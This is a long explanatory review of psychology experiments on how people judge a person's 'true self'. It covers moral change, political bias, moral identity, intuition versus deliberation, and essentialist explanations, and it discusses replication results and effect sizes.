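A friend's opinion of homosexuality may affect whether the friend sees Lynn's desires for women as the real Lynn. Psychologists test for this kind of influence by varying how good a person's behaviour is, or who judges it, while keeping the rest of the story the same. Using this method, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people tend to place whatever they think is morally good in the true self (the good-true-self tendency). Besides the experiment with Mark's story, the researchers ran two studies about people who had changed.

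### Changes for the better and for the worse

In Study 1, 130 people read about twelve individuals whose behavior had changed. Each story began with an instruction to imagine someone different from the reader in almost every way. Four individuals had changed for the better, four had changed for the worse, and four had made a morally neutral change, such as switching between a Mac and a PC. For example, some participants read that Omar used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect, while others read that he had changed in the opposite direction.

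Participants then chose whether Omar's "true self", his "surface self" or neither had caused the new behaviour. The researchers defined the true self as the deepest and most essential aspect of his being, and the surface self as what he had learned from society or other people. Participants also rated, from 1 to 9, how far Omar was now being true to the deepest aspects of his being. On both questions, they saw more of the true self in changes for the better than in changes for the worse.

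The effect was large. Whether the change was good, bad or neutral accounted for about 39% of the variation in people's choices between selves, after setting aside the variation due to other factors (a partial eta squared of 0.39). For the nine-point rating, the figure was about 33%. With only 130 participants, these estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 25% to 51%.

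In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated the study with 803 Americans. Their paper is a Registered Report, so reviewers accepted the plan in advance, and Chambers (2025) confirms in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"* that none of the data existed at that point. Lee and Feldman removed the characters' names and sexes, so that a father became a parent, but otherwise kept close to the original stories.

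They found the same pattern. Out of four changes of each kind, participants attributed an average of 2.72 good changes, 2.14 bad ones and 1.46 neutral ones to the true self. On the nine-point scale, the averages were 6.81 for good changes, 5.23 for bad and 5.74 for neutral. Neutral changes came last in the count but second on the scale, perhaps because someone who switches from cats to dogs reveals little about their deepest self but isn't being false to it either.

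The difference is one of degree, since participants still attributed more than half of the bad changes to the true self. Lee and Feldman also asked them to rate separately, from 0 to 100, how far each change reflected the true self and the surface self. Good changes scored higher than bad ones for the true self (68.4 against 54.9), but almost the same for the surface self (47.4 against 47.6). So people were less willing to say that bad behaviour showed who someone really was, but they did not see it as more superficial than good behaviour.

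Of the eight pairs of moral changes, the pair about alcoholism is closest to Frankfurt's unwilling addict. When the change was for the better, 267 of 408 participants attributed it to the true self. When it was for the worse, 139 of 395 did, and 238 chose the surface self. On the nine-point scale, the gap between the good and bad changes was larger for this pair than for any other, even though participants rated its good change the least good of the set and its bad change the least bad. So moral approval can't be the whole explanation. People may also think of alcoholism as an illness, or as something that overpowers the drinker, which is how Frankfurt described the addict's craving.

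One pair showed the opposite pattern. Only 180 of 408 participants attributed a boss's change for the better to the true self, whereas 233 of 395 did so for a change for the worse. Perhaps people suspect that a boss who starts behaving well has professional reasons. On the nine-point scale, however, participants rated even the boss as truer to himself or herself after a good change.

### The judge's politics

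Study 1 did not show whether people respond to what is good or to what they think is good. Study 2 separated the two by having 201 people judge changes that liberals and conservatives might be expected to value differently. Four characters moved in a conservative direction, from gay to straight, unpatriotic to patriotic, atheist to religious, or promiscuous to monogamous. Four moved in a liberal direction. One stopped denying global warming and began supporting the environment, one gave up sexism, one went from greedy to generous, and one stopped vandalising abortion clinics. Participants rated whether something deep within the person had always been calling them to live in the new way, so that their true self had now emerged.

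Liberals and conservatives each saw more of the true self in changes that matched their own politics. This is a statistical interaction, because the effect of the change's direction depended on the judge's politics. Its partial eta squared was only 0.04, meaning that about 4% of the variation in how differently people rated the two kinds of change was associated with their politics.

In Lee and Feldman's replication, the figure was 0.35. Liberals gave the liberal changes an average of 6.11 out of 9 and the conservative changes 4.89. Conservatives gave the liberal changes 5.57 and the conservative changes 6.63. Self-described independents rated the two kinds about equally.

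Most of the disagreement was about the conservative changes. Extremely liberal participants gave these an average of 4.34 and extremely conservative participants gave them 7.03, while the corresponding averages for the liberal changes were 6.22 and 5.54. The gap for the liberal changes may be smaller because conservatives don't object to generosity and few of them approve of vandalism. Participants rated the change from greed to generosity as the least distinctively liberal of the four. Where both sides approve of a change, they largely agree that it reveals the true self.

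### Why one effect shrank and the other grew

The effect of moral goodness on the choice between selves fell from 0.39 in the original study to 0.20 in the replication, and its effect on the nine-point rating fell from 0.33 to 0.22. Lee and Feldman had suspected the original figures were too high. Small studies often overestimate effects, partly because striking results are easier to publish.

But much of the drop may come from the choice of statistical test. Researchers can analyse three sets of ratings from the same people with either a multivariate or a univariate test, and the univariate test usually gives a smaller partial eta squared for the same data. The degrees of freedom, which depend on the form of the test, indicate that the original team used a multivariate test and that Lee and Feldman used a univariate one. Applying the univariate formula to the original test statistics gives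 roughly 0.24 for the choice and 0.20 for the rating, close to the replication's 0.20 and 0.22. This approximation suggests that the moral effect may hardly have shrunk.

The choice of test makes no difference to the political effect, because that analysis compares only two kinds of change. Chance is also unlikely to explain the larger effect, since the original confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.11 and the new one runs from 0.29 to 0.41. The original study made everyone choose between "liberal" and "conservative". Lee and Feldman also offered "independent" and "other", and their main comparison left out 171 people without a clear allegiance. Leaving them out probably made the effect larger, but it can't account for most of the increase, because an analysis that placed all 803 participants on a seven-point political scale gave almost the same figure (0.34).

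Lee and Feldman also asked participants whether the changes were liberal or conservative, which may have made them think about politics. American politics had probably also become more polarised by 2022, when they collected their data. One reviewer worried that participants who had just stated their politics might try to answer consistently with them, but in the published procedure the question about participants' own politics comes at the end. Nobody has tested which of these differences mattered. The direction of the political effect is well supported, but its size may depend a good deal on when and how researchers ask.

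The sample was also unusual. Everyone in it was a native English speaker born and living in the United States who did small paid tasks on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers admitted only people with at least 5,000 approved tasks, many of whom have presumably taken part in a lot of psychology studies and may guess what researchers are looking for. Liberals outnumbered conservatives by almost two to one. Some participants also complained that the characters changed abruptly and for no stated reason, which left them too little information to judge by. People who judge a friend or a brother usually know much more, so their own values may influence their answer less.

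### Social norms and general beliefs about people

Lee and Feldman found that participants who thought a change was more in line with social norms also saw slightly more of the true self in it. One might expect the opposite if people took the true self to be whatever a person would be without pressure from others. On the rating scales, most correlations were between 0.07 and 0.21 for the stories in Study 1 and between 0.10 and 0.30 for those in Study 2. Even a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation, and the choice between true self and surface self showed no correlation with norms.

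These correlations do not show that norms shape judgements about the true self, because people may simply assume that others approve of the same things they do. In Study 1, ratings of how moral a change was and how well it fitted social norms were fairly closely related, with most correlations between 0.40 and 0.70.

Lee and Feldman also asked people directly to rate how morally good and how morally bad the true self is, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants gave their own true self an average of 82.8 for good and 15.0 for bad, and the average person's true self 71.8 for good and 27.2 for bad. The difference looks like self-flattery, but as *'True self' Journal Club* points out, a wish to look good cannot explain why people also see goodness in others.

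Participants who thought more highly of the average person's true self tended to rate good changes in the stories higher, but the correlation was only 0.28. So someone can see the true self in a particular good deed without having an especially high opinion of people in general.

### Misanthropes and other countries

If the tendency to see the true self as good came from a cheerful view of other people, misanthropes should not have it. De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues tested this in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* with 280 Americans, and excluded 18 of them for failing an attention check. They measured misanthropy by asking how far participants agreed with statements such as "If you do not watch yourself, people will take advantage of you". Each participant read six stories about characters who changed morally, either all for the better or all for the worse. Some participants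 predicted whether the characters would return to their old behaviour, while others rated how true the characters were to their deepest selves after the change.

The more misanthropic participants were more likely to predict that a reformed character would relapse. But misanthropy made no detectable difference to the true-self ratings. Among the 39 most misanthropic people who gave such ratings, good changes averaged 5.92 out of 9 and bad changes 4.10.

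De Freitas and colleagues conclude that misanthropy is superficial, but their scale mainly measures distrust. Someone can expect people to cheat and still believe, without contradiction, that cheats betray their better selves. People who think humans are fundamentally bad would be a better test, and the scale may not identify them. Still, the result shows that people can tend to see the true self as good without expecting good behaviour from others.

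The same team compared the United States with Colombia, Singapore and Russia, partly because people in those three countries tend to think of themselves more in terms of their relationships, while Americans tend to focus on what makes them distinct as individuals. To check this, the researchers asked participants to complete twenty sentences beginning "I am", and the Americans described themselves in more individual terms than the other three groups.

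After excluding people who failed an attention check, the researchers had 119 participants in the United States, 204 in Colombia, 102 in Singapore and 126 in Russia. Participants read the stories from Study 1, with the characters' names changed to local ones in the three countries other than the United States. In all four countries, participants attributed good changes to the true self more often than bad ones, and the gap did not differ significantly between countries.

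Countries differed in how readily people spoke of the true self at all. Out of four good changes, Americans attributed an average of 2.51 to it, Russians 2.15, Singaporeans 1.77 and Colombians 1.68, the last two both less than half. Singaporeans and Colombians might have less use for the idea, or the translated phrase might not mean quite the same thing in Spanish.

These comparisons support the idea that the tendency is universal, but they do not establish it. The participants outside the United States came from public universities and were mostly young, and the researchers excluded 68 of the 170 people recruited in Singapore. The groups may also have been too small to reveal a moderate difference between countries. De Freitas and colleagues would like to see tests in small-scale societies, such as hunter-gatherer groups, whose members may be less familiar with talk of finding oneself.

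### Moral change and being the same person

Related experiments test whether people think someone is still the same person after a change. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, told 148 Americans about Jim, who receives a partial brain transplant after an accident. In one version, his mind is unchanged. In the others, he loses either the ability to recognise objects, his memories of his own life, his desires, or his moral conscience. Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they disagreed that the recipient was still Jim.

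The average was 2.3 when nothing in Jim's mind had changed and 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, which was not a significant difference. It was 3.7 when he lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he lost his conscience. These participants gave more weight to morality than to memory, which many philosophers since Locke have thought makes someone the same person over time. When Strohminger and Nichols asked people to explain their answers, 61% of those who read about the lost conscience said that morality itself gives a person their identity. Only 34% of those who read about amnesia said the same of memory, and others thought memory loss mattered because it would change Jim's character.

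In a second study, 209 Americans imagined pills that each permanently removed one of 62 traits, and rated how much each pill would change a person. Moral traits averaged 60.7%, personality traits 51.8%, desires and preferences 40.4%, memories 39.2% and perception 37.7%. The categories overlapped somewhat, as participants rated losing shyness (57.3%) as a slightly bigger change than losing virtuousness (57.1%). Knowing how to ride a bicycle ranked near the bottom.

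Psychopathy had the highest score of the moral traits. Participants thought a pill that cured it would change a person more (73.6%) than a pill that removed their empathy (64.3%). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people's true selves are good, because if psychopathy were outside the true self, curing it should leave the person more fully themselves. People may think both that the cured psychopath is almost a different person and that this different person is who he was meant to be, much as they do with Scrooge. The pill study shows that moral traits matter a great deal to identity, but the evidence that people favour the good ones comes from the studies of change for better and worse. De Freitas and colleagues do cite work by Tobia which found that identity also depends more on morally good traits than on bad ones.

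Imagined transplants and pills are far from anything people have experienced, so Strohminger and Nichols went on to study families in which someone really had changed. The participants in *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015) were relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Frontotemporal dementia often affects how people treat others, Alzheimer's disease usually begins with memory loss, and ALS mainly affects movement. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*, 248 family members took part.

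Patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed least like themselves. *Neurodegeneration and Identity* reports that damage to moral capacities was the main predictor of whether a patient still seemed to be the same person, and that memory loss had no measurable effect. In the transplant story, by contrast, amnesia had made a clear difference. People may overestimate how much memory will matter to them until they live with someone who is losing it.

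The same relatives judged both how the patient's morals had changed and whether the patient was still the same person. A wife whose husband has become callous may be so hurt that she calls him a stranger, and the hurt could influence both answers. Even if it does, her reaction is evidence of what makes someone seem like a stranger to the people who know him best.

Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, repeated the 2014 work and also compared morality with ideology and religion. FORRT's *The essential moral self* lists this as the only recorded replication and classes it as successful.

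### Two versions of Jim

People's ideas about the true self may also affect other judgements about someone's mind. In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) examined four kinds of judgement that earlier researchers had found to depend on whether the person judging approves of the behaviour: what someone values, whether they are happy, whether they are weak-willed, and how much praise or blame they deserve.

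Their first experiment used two stories about another man called Jim. In one, he believes in racial equality, as do most people in his culture. But he sometimes feels a pull towards racial discrimination and acts on it, and he wishes he could stop feeling it. In the other story, loosely based on Huckleberry Finn, Jim lives in an extremely racist culture and believes that he ought to favour his own race. He sometimes feels a pull towards racial equality and acts on it, and he wishes he could stop feeling that.

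The two conflicts have the same structure. Each Jim thinks his pull is wrong, so by Watson's test he does not value what it draws him towards. Each also wants to be rid of it, so by Frankfurt's test it is not his own. If people used "values" as Watson or Lewis proposed, they should say that the first Jim does not value discrimination and the second does not value equality.

Fifty-four undergraduates each read one of the stories. They rated how far they agreed that, "despite his conscious beliefs", Jim actually values what he is drawn towards, from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree). The average was 4.41 when he was drawn towards equality and 6.63 when he was drawn towards discrimination. Participants leaned towards agreeing that Jim values equality, and more clearly disagreed that he values discrimination.

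They then rated whether Jim's feelings, beliefs and true self were drawing him that way. Their ratings of his feelings and beliefs were about the same for both stories, so they seem to have understood the two conflicts in the same way. But they agreed more that his true self was drawing him towards equality (4.07) than towards discrimination (5.63).

To see whether this could explain the judgements about what Jim values, the researchers used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference between two groups disappears after allowing for their answers to another question. The correlation between which story people read and their answers about Jim's values was initially 0.50. After allowing for the other three ratings, the link fell to 0.34, and only the true-self rating contributed reliably. This supports the explanation but leaves much of the difference unexplained. It also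 doesn't show which judgement led to the other. Participants had already answered the question about values, and someone who had just said that Jim values equality might go on to say that his true self does too.

### Happiness, weakness of will, praise and blame

The second experiment, with 161 participants, was about happiness. In one of its stories, Maria is a devoted mother who still makes time for her old friends. In another, she spends her time partying with celebrities and is no longer honest or kind to old friends unless they know someone famous. Both stories say that she feels good almost every day, rarely feels bad, and is highly satisfied with her life, so psychologists who study happiness would call her happy in both.

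Across four such pairs, participants rated the good characters' happiness at an average of 6.25 out of 7 and the bad characters' at 5.21. They were also more inclined to think that the bad characters felt very differently about their lives deep down (5.35 against 3.93). But the bad characters' average happiness rating was still well above the middle of the scale, even though they included a nurse who poisons patients. Some participants may also have inferred from experience that a woman who drops her friends for celebrities is probably lonelier than she admits, which would be a judgement about Maria's circumstances rather than the goodness of her true self.

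To study weakness of will, the researchers used stories about a professional assassin or a robber. In one version, John the assassin decides it would be best to quit, but the next day he is swayed by the money and kills someone. In the other, he decides it would be best to carry on, but the next day he is swayed by the feeling that killing is wrong and looks for a peaceful job. Both times he abandons his decision while still sure it was right. A sample of 139 participants rated the lapse into crime 5.73 out of 9 for weakness of will and the lapse into moral behavior only 2.74.

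De Freitas and colleagues gave the same stories to another 280 Americans, and even the most misanthropic participants showed the pattern. The experiment never mentioned the true self, so the flattering sound of the phrase could not have influenced their answers.

However, the true self seems to explain only a little of this asymmetry. On average, participants rated the lapse into crime only 3.42 out of 9 for going against the man's true self, and the lapse into decency 2.67. This difference hardly suggests that they thought the assassin was gentle deep down. Controlling for this rating and for how far each man had gone against his decision reduced the correlation between which story participants read and their judgements of weakness only from 0.66 to 0.60. People may simply be reluctant to call a man weak for failing to commit a murder, because "weak" is a criticism.

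The fourth experiment, with 327 participants, compared deliberate and impulsive actions. In one story, Jack smashes a car window, either calmly or in a fit of uncontrollable anger. In another, he gives a homeless man his only jacket, either deliberately or out of uncontrollable sympathy. Participants blamed people less for impulsive wrongs (7.24 out of 9) than for deliberate ones (7.93), but did not praise them significantly less for impulsive kindness (6.66) than for deliberate kindness (6.96). The difference between these two patterns was only marginally significant (p = .08), so this is the weakest of the four asymmetries.

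In this experiment, participants thought that impulsive wrongs reflected the true self less (6.11) than deliberate wrongs did (7.11), while impulsive and deliberate good actions both scored about 7.1. Participants were therefore quite willing to see a calm, deliberate wrong as an expression of who someone really is. Whether the action was good or bad mattered mainly when emotion had carried the person away.

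This experiment also tested Frankfurt's idea more directly by asking participants whether the person wanted to have the impulse. Earlier researchers had suggested that such second-order desires explain why people excuse an angry outburst but not an outburst of sympathy. Participants' answers did not account for the pattern of praise and blame, but their true-self ratings accounted for part of it.

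The first four experiments only measured beliefs about the true self, so the fifth tried to change them. The researchers told 570 people that John was either good or evil deep down, and then gave them one of the earlier stories, in which he was drawn towards something bad, lived badly or did something wrong. If people usually assume that the true self is good, telling them that John's is evil should weaken the asymmetries.

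Participants who read that John was evil deep down were somewhat more likely to say that he valued discrimination, was happy in a bad life, was weak-willed when he gave up crime, and deserved blame for impulsive wrongs. The differences were 0.53 standard deviations for happiness, 0.35 for blame, 0.16 for weakness of will and 0.10 for valuing. With about seventy people in each group, the last two could easily be due to chance.

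The happiness result counts against a simpler explanation, that people withhold the word "happy" from anyone they disapprove of. Participants presumably disapproved more of the evil John, yet they called him happier. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe suggest that the effects were modest because people kept looking for some good in him, as audiences do with Darth Vader. Beliefs about the true self may also be only one of several causes of the asymmetries. And besides being told that John's true self was evil, participants were told that he had no compassion and never felt any remorse about that period of his life. This alone would be a good reason to think that a bad life didn't trouble him.

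## Do people think the gut or the head reveals what someone truly wants?

Frankfurt in 1971 and Watson in 1975 both sided with a person's reflective part over cravings and urges. Popular advice tends to favour feelings, as when people tell a friend agonising over a proposal to follow her heart. Psychologists usually study this disagreement by contrasting intuition, which is fast and effortless, with deliberation, which is slow and controlled. In their stories, they often call these a person's "gut" and "head".

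The contrast between gut and head only roughly matches the philosophers' distinctions. A gut feeling can be a hunch that something is wrong, and a man can deliberate at length about how to get more heroin. But if people give reflection the authority that Frankfurt and Watson gave it, they should usually side with the head when it conflicts with the gut.

### When neither option is better

The addict's reflective side is also the good one, so Knobe suggests looking at a conflict in which most people have no opinion about which option is better. In his example, a student named Sandra strongly wants to study subject A, but whenever she thinks about it, she concludes that she should study subject B. She wishes she could stop wanting to study A. Knobe says most people see the desire for A as coming from her true self, the opposite of what one would expect from the philosophers' theories.

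But his story gives Sandra more than a gut feeling. She stays up at night reading about A and writes about it in her journal. On Sripada's theory, these are signs of a care, so people may be responding to how much A matters to her rather than to her desire being unreflective.

People also link intuition with authenticity more broadly, in their ideas about how to make decisions. Oktar and Lombrozo's *Deciding to be Authentic* opens with Charles Darwin, who listed the reasons for marrying and the reasons against, including "less money for books", before he got engaged. Many modern readers find the list comical, though they would think it sensible to choose a pension that way. Earlier researchers had found that people recommend intuition for choices with no objective measure of success and rely on it more where they consider themselves experts. Oktar and Lombrozo suspected that people also recommend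 it when they want a decision to reflect who someone really is.

The researchers tested this in five experiments. In the first, 654 participants recommended intuition for some kinds of decision and deliberation for others. In the second, 555 participants judged people who had decided by intuition or by deliberation. The researchers wanted to know whether intuitive decisions seemed more authentic and whether they seemed to show more commitment, since Darwin's fiancée might have preferred a declaration of love to a list that he could revise later. How someone decided affected both judgements, but only the authenticity judgements varied across kinds of decision in the same way as the recommendations.

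A third experiment, with 631 participants, repeated these results and ruled out some other explanations, such as the idea that people find intuition more reliable for certain decisions. In the last two experiments, with 177 and 526 participants, the researchers varied how important it was for a decision to be authentic. This changed how strongly people recommended intuition and how much they endorsed advice from a human expert or an algorithm.

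The last two experiments directly changed how important authenticity was, so they are good evidence that people connect authenticity with intuition. But recommending that a woman choose a husband by intuition is different from judging that her intuition shows what she wants when it conflicts with her considered opinion. The connection might also be weaker when someone is intuitively drawn to something bad.

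### Mark's belief and his feelings

Newman, Bloom and Knobe's Study 3 used the story of Mark, who is attracted to men but believes homosexuality is wrong. De Freitas and colleagues report that liberals were more likely to see the desire as part of his true self, while conservatives were more likely to see the belief that way.

Liberals might have given this answer because they trust feelings in general, and conservatives might have given theirs because they trust convictions. The researchers therefore also used a version in which Mark believes that homosexuality is acceptable but has negative feelings about it. Someone who always sides with feeling should say that the negative feelings are the real Mark. Newman and colleagues concluded that people's tendency to see the true self as good did not depend on whether a belief or a feeling drove a person's behaviour.

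One story can't settle the matter, because people have particular opinions about sexuality. Many liberals think that sexual orientation is lasting and that religious teaching about it comes from outside the person, so they might call the attraction deeper for reasons that have little to do with whether they think it is good. Lee and Feldman repeated the studies of people who had changed, but not this one. Later experiments with a similar design cover a wider range of conflicts.

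### Buying a sandwich and stealing one

*The Head, Heart, and Soul* reports the most extensive of these experiments, on how people understand conflicts between intuition and deliberation. In Study 1, 1,199 participants judged whether they or someone else truly wanted to do something. Four actions were harmless, such as buying a sandwich or changing a supplier, and four were similar but bad, such as stealing a sandwich or changing to a supplier that used child labour. For some participants the gut favoured the action and the head opposed it, and for others it was the reverse. They answered on a scale whose midpoint, 4, meant no true preference either way.

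Participants were slightly more inclined to say that the person truly wanted to act when the gut favoured acting (an average of 3.44) than when the head did (3.18), a difference of 0.18 standard deviations. They were much more inclined to say so when the action was harmless (3.98) than when it was bad (2.63), a difference of 0.91 standard deviations.

The small preference for the gut depended on whether the story mentioned the head or the gut first. It was clear when the head came first (3.56 against 3.13) but not when the gut did (3.31 against 3.22). The researchers balanced the order, so it doesn't explain the overall result, but the difference suggests that a minor change in wording can nearly remove the effect.

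Participants distinguished more sharply between harmless and bad actions when they imagined themselves in the story. Harmless actions averaged 4.03 and bad ones 2.31 when participants judged themselves, compared with 3.94 and 2.95 when they judged other people. This could be vanity, but people also know more about their own wishes than about a stranger's, and most presumably don't want to steal a sandwich.

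The same point makes the large effect of badness harder to interpret. Stealing is risky as well as wrong, and few people want to do it. A participant who reads that a man's gut feeling is to steal might therefore reasonably doubt that he truly wants to, even without believing that his true self is good.

### What people say reveals a true preference

The researchers also asked participants what revealed the person's true preference. For the harmless actions, 60% of those who chose between gut and head chose the gut in the story about coffee, and 57% did in the story about buying a sandwich. Neither of the two business decisions produced a clear majority. These results fit Oktar and Lombrozo's finding that people recommend intuition for only some kinds of decision, and suggest that Knobe's "most people" would often be a modest majority.

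When stealing was an option, participants more often said that the side opposing it revealed the true preference. If the head favoured stealing, 40% chose the gut and 15% the head. If the gut favoured stealing, 37% chose the head and 25% the gut.

In two supplementary studies, people gave their general theory without first judging a case. In the first, 199 people imagined someone facing a decision about right and wrong, such as whether to steal or to cheat on a spouse, and said what would indicate the person's true preference. More than half chose automatic "gut" instinct and more than a third chose careful thought. Only 14 of the 197 who picked one of the three answers (about 7%) chose whatever most people would agree is good or right.

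The supplement is inconsistent about the other two answers. Its text gives 65% for intuition and 29% for deliberation, while its table gives about 54% and 36%. The table is probably more accurate, because the reported statistical test implies that 14 people chose goodness, which matches only the table. The mention of "most people" might have discouraged some participants from choosing the goodness answer, since what someone truly wants may differ from what others approve of. The second study, with 200 people, therefore described that answer simply as whatever is good or right. Its share rose only to 11.5%, while 56% chose intuition and 30% chose deliberation.

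Hardly anyone mentions goodness when giving their general theory, although it strongly affects their judgements of particular cases. The researchers conclude that people believe the gut or the head reveals what someone truly wants, and don't notice how much their view of the outcome influences which one they pick. Similarly, an editor might believe that she judges articles by their clarity, but still find the ones she agrees with clearer.

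That conclusion is probably right about many participants but seems too strong for others. In the stories about stealing, about four in ten participants said the true preference was the right thing to do. The figure was similar for recommending a harmful product and closer to half for the unethical supplier. Many people therefore mentioned morality when judging a specific case, even though they rarely chose it as a general rule.

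A participant's two answers may also be consistent. She could believe that the gut reveals what people want, and think that a man tempted to steal has a deeper gut feeling that it is wrong. She would then be keeping her theory but redescribing the man's mind, since the story says that his gut favours stealing. Whether or not her answers are consistent, her stated rule is a poor guide to what she will say about him. The same may be true of a philosopher who sincerely reports that reflection is what matters in the addict's case.

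### Political disagreements

Contested political issues provide a fairer test than theft, because each option has many supporters. The researchers chose abortion, immigration, climate change and gun control for Study 2 of *The Head, Heart, and Soul* after asking 300 people about a longer list. They compared these issues with harmless choices, such as Mac or PC and cat or dog. About half of the 800 participants judged the political conflicts.

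On a seven-point scale where higher numbers meant that the person truly preferred the option Democrats tend to favour, Democrats averaged 4.22 and Republicans 3.86, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Participants' politics mattered whichever option the gut favoured, but far less than the difference between stealing and buying a sandwich did in Study 1. Much of that earlier effect may arise because nearly everyone rejects theft.

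In this study, the gut influenced judgements of the political conflicts, and influenced judgements of the harmless choices even more. The reported statistics imply that which option the gut favoured accounted for about 11% of the variation in answers, after setting aside variation due to other factors, compared with about 1% in Study 1. Perhaps people rely on the gut more when they judge which of two named options someone wants than when they judge whether someone wants to do a single thing. The difference between the studies makes it hard to give a single figure for how much people favour intuition.

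A supplementary study of 409 people was closer in design to Mark's story. Each participant read about four people with conflicts over abortion, global warming, sexual behaviour and patriotism. In one version, Sarah has a gut feeling that she shouldn't believe in global warming, but after long thought she feels that she should treat it as a serious problem. In the other version, the two are reversed. The researchers scored each participant from −4, for siding with the head every time, to 4, for siding with the gut every time.

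| Which option the gut favoured | Liberal participants | Conservative participants |
|---|---|---|
| The liberal option | 1.71 | 0.31 |
| The conservative option | −0.02 | 1.14 |

Overall, participants leaned slightly towards the gut, with an average of 0.79. But liberals and conservatives disagreed about how the same person should find out what she wanted. When the gut favoured the liberal option, 56% of liberals on average said that she should listen to her gut, while 59% of conservatives said that she should think for a long time. When the gut favoured the conservative option, liberals tended to recommend long thought and conservatives tended to recommend the gut. This supports the conclusion of Newman and colleagues' Study 3. Because this study used several issues, opinions about sexuality are a less likely explanation.

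Fewer than 6% of participants in this study said that the person should follow social norms, and the researchers again took this to mean that people were unaware of the influence of their values. But the available answers referred to what other people would choose or say the person should choose, and none referred to what was right. Participants who were aware of relying on their own morals would therefore have had to write in an answer.

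A simpler explanation for some of these results could be that people expect others to agree with them. In August 2020, the researchers told 608 people about a voter who was torn between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Trump's supporters were much more inclined than Biden's to say that the voter truly preferred Trump (5.07 against 3.60 on a seven-point scale) and to predict that he would vote for Trump. They leaned the same way when the story said only that "part of him" favoured each candidate. Similarly, in a study of 406 people, vaccinated participants were more likely to predict that a man who was undecided about a COVID-19 vaccine would get one.

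Participants in the vaccine study predicted what Chris would do, not what Chris truly wanted. When they explained their predictions, 55% appealed to the gut or the head, with remarks such as "Gut feelings usually win when deciding something", and only 12% appealed to norms. People can make such predictions without a theory of the true self. Without other evidence, it is fairly sensible to guess that a stranger will do what you think is reasonable.

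Study 4 is better evidence that goodness matters. About 800 participants read about someone whose gut and head disagreed about abortion, and the researchers described this person's true self as either fundamentally good or bad. Participants placed the good person's true preference closer to their own opinion, at an average distance of 2.13 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 2.75 for the bad person. The description should have made little difference if people only assumed that others share their opinions. Whether the gut favoured the pro-choice or the pro-life option made no detectable difference.

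This experiment also let participants say that the person had no true preference. About a third said so when the true self was good, and almost half did when it was bad. Making participants choose between gut and head may therefore make it seem that everyone thinks the person has a true preference. Someone who is torn about abortion, for example, might not have made up her mind.

The researchers suggest that talk of gut and head helps people justify the answer they already favour, but their evidence is mixed. Another 1,004 people read what they believed was part of an interview about abortion. Pro-choice and pro-life participants disagreed about the speaker's true preference when the speaker said which side the gut and the head each favoured, but not when the speaker only mentioned being conflicted. In the election study, by contrast, participants' own preferences affected their answers even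 when the story didn't mention gut or head, although they were less confident in those answers.

Participants in the abortion study could also try to change the speaker's mind by sending a note. About 19% did so when they knew which side the gut and head favoured, compared with 11% when the speaker had a definite opinion and 14% when the speaker was conflicted but gave no details. The difference between 19% and 14% could easily be due to chance. Even so, the notes suggest that these judgements may have a practical effect, because people may feel entitled to press a friend harder if they think the friend already agrees with them deep down.

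### People who trust reason and people who trust feeling

These averages may hide differences between people. In *True to which self?*, Kokkoris, Hoelzl and Alós-Ferrer (2019) studied one such difference, "lay rationalism", which is a person's tendency to rely on reason over feelings when making decisions. They examined how satisfied people are after resisting or giving in to temptation. Across two pilot studies and nine main studies, with 3,264 participants in total, they found that the more people relied on reason, the more satisfied they were with restraint.

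If two sisters each refuse a slice of cake, the one who trusts her reason might feel that she acted as herself, while the one who trusts her feelings might feel that she obeyed somebody else's rule. The paper's title suggests an explanation of this kind. But being satisfied with a choice is different from judging that it reflects one's true self. The second sister might be sorry to have missed the cake and still think that she really wanted to stay healthy.

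The finding is at least a reason to be cautious about saying that people in general favour the gut. In the surveys of people's general theories, a slim majority chose intuition, but about a third chose careful thought. Frankfurt and Watson may not need to defend their preference for reflection to that third.

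## Why do people see the good side as the real one, and does that discredit deep-self theories?

People's judgements about the true self depend more on what they think is good than on any general trust in feeling or reason. Psychologists have offered several explanations for this, which also matter for the philosophical theories. If people see goodness in the true self only because they project it there, philosophers' reactions to the addict and to Huckleberry Finn may be no more reliable than anyone else's.

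### Hidden essences

One explanation appeals to psychological essentialism, the tendency to think that things have a deeper nature that is hard to observe. Someone who thinks this way about tigers will say a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. As De Freitas and colleagues note, the tendency appears early in childhood and takes similar forms in different cultures. On this explanation, the true self is just the essence that people attribute to a person.

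If that is right, people should describe the true self much as they describe other essences, and anything that makes them more essentialist in general should strengthen their belief in true selves. Christy, Schlegel and Cimpian tested both predictions in eight studies published in 2019. In the first four, participants attributed to the true self features that people typically attribute to essences, such as being unchangeable. In the fifth, participants who believed more firmly in true selves also tended to hold other essentialist beliefs. In the last three, changing participants' essentialist beliefs about things other than the self changed how strongly they believed in true selves. These three are the most persuasive, because two beliefs can go together without either causing the other.

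None of the studies tested whether people believe the true self is good. Andrew Christy pointed this out when he reviewed Lee and Feldman's replication, which had cited the 2019 paper as evidence that essentialism contributes to this belief. According to the published *Reply to decision letter reviews*, he said that the studies had examined only the belief that true selves exist, and Lee and Feldman changed their citations. The difference matters because someone could believe that everybody has a fixed essence and that it is selfish.

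De Freitas and colleagues accept that essentialism doesn't explain why people connect a person's essence with morality in particular, or why they think the essence is good. Part of their answer is that people see goodness in the essences of other things too. In one experiment, participants read about a nation with morally good laws in some regions and morally bad laws in others. They tended to conclude that the good laws better reflected the nation's true essence. Strohminger and colleagues add that people think rock bands, universities and conferences keep more of their identity when they improve than when they get worse.

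These results count against any explanation that applies only to human beings, but they extend the pattern to more things without explaining it. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may think of a thing's essence in terms of its purpose. This is plausible for a conference, which has a purpose and can serve it badly. For human beings, the explanation requires a belief that their purpose is to be morally good, and the researchers offer this only as a possibility.

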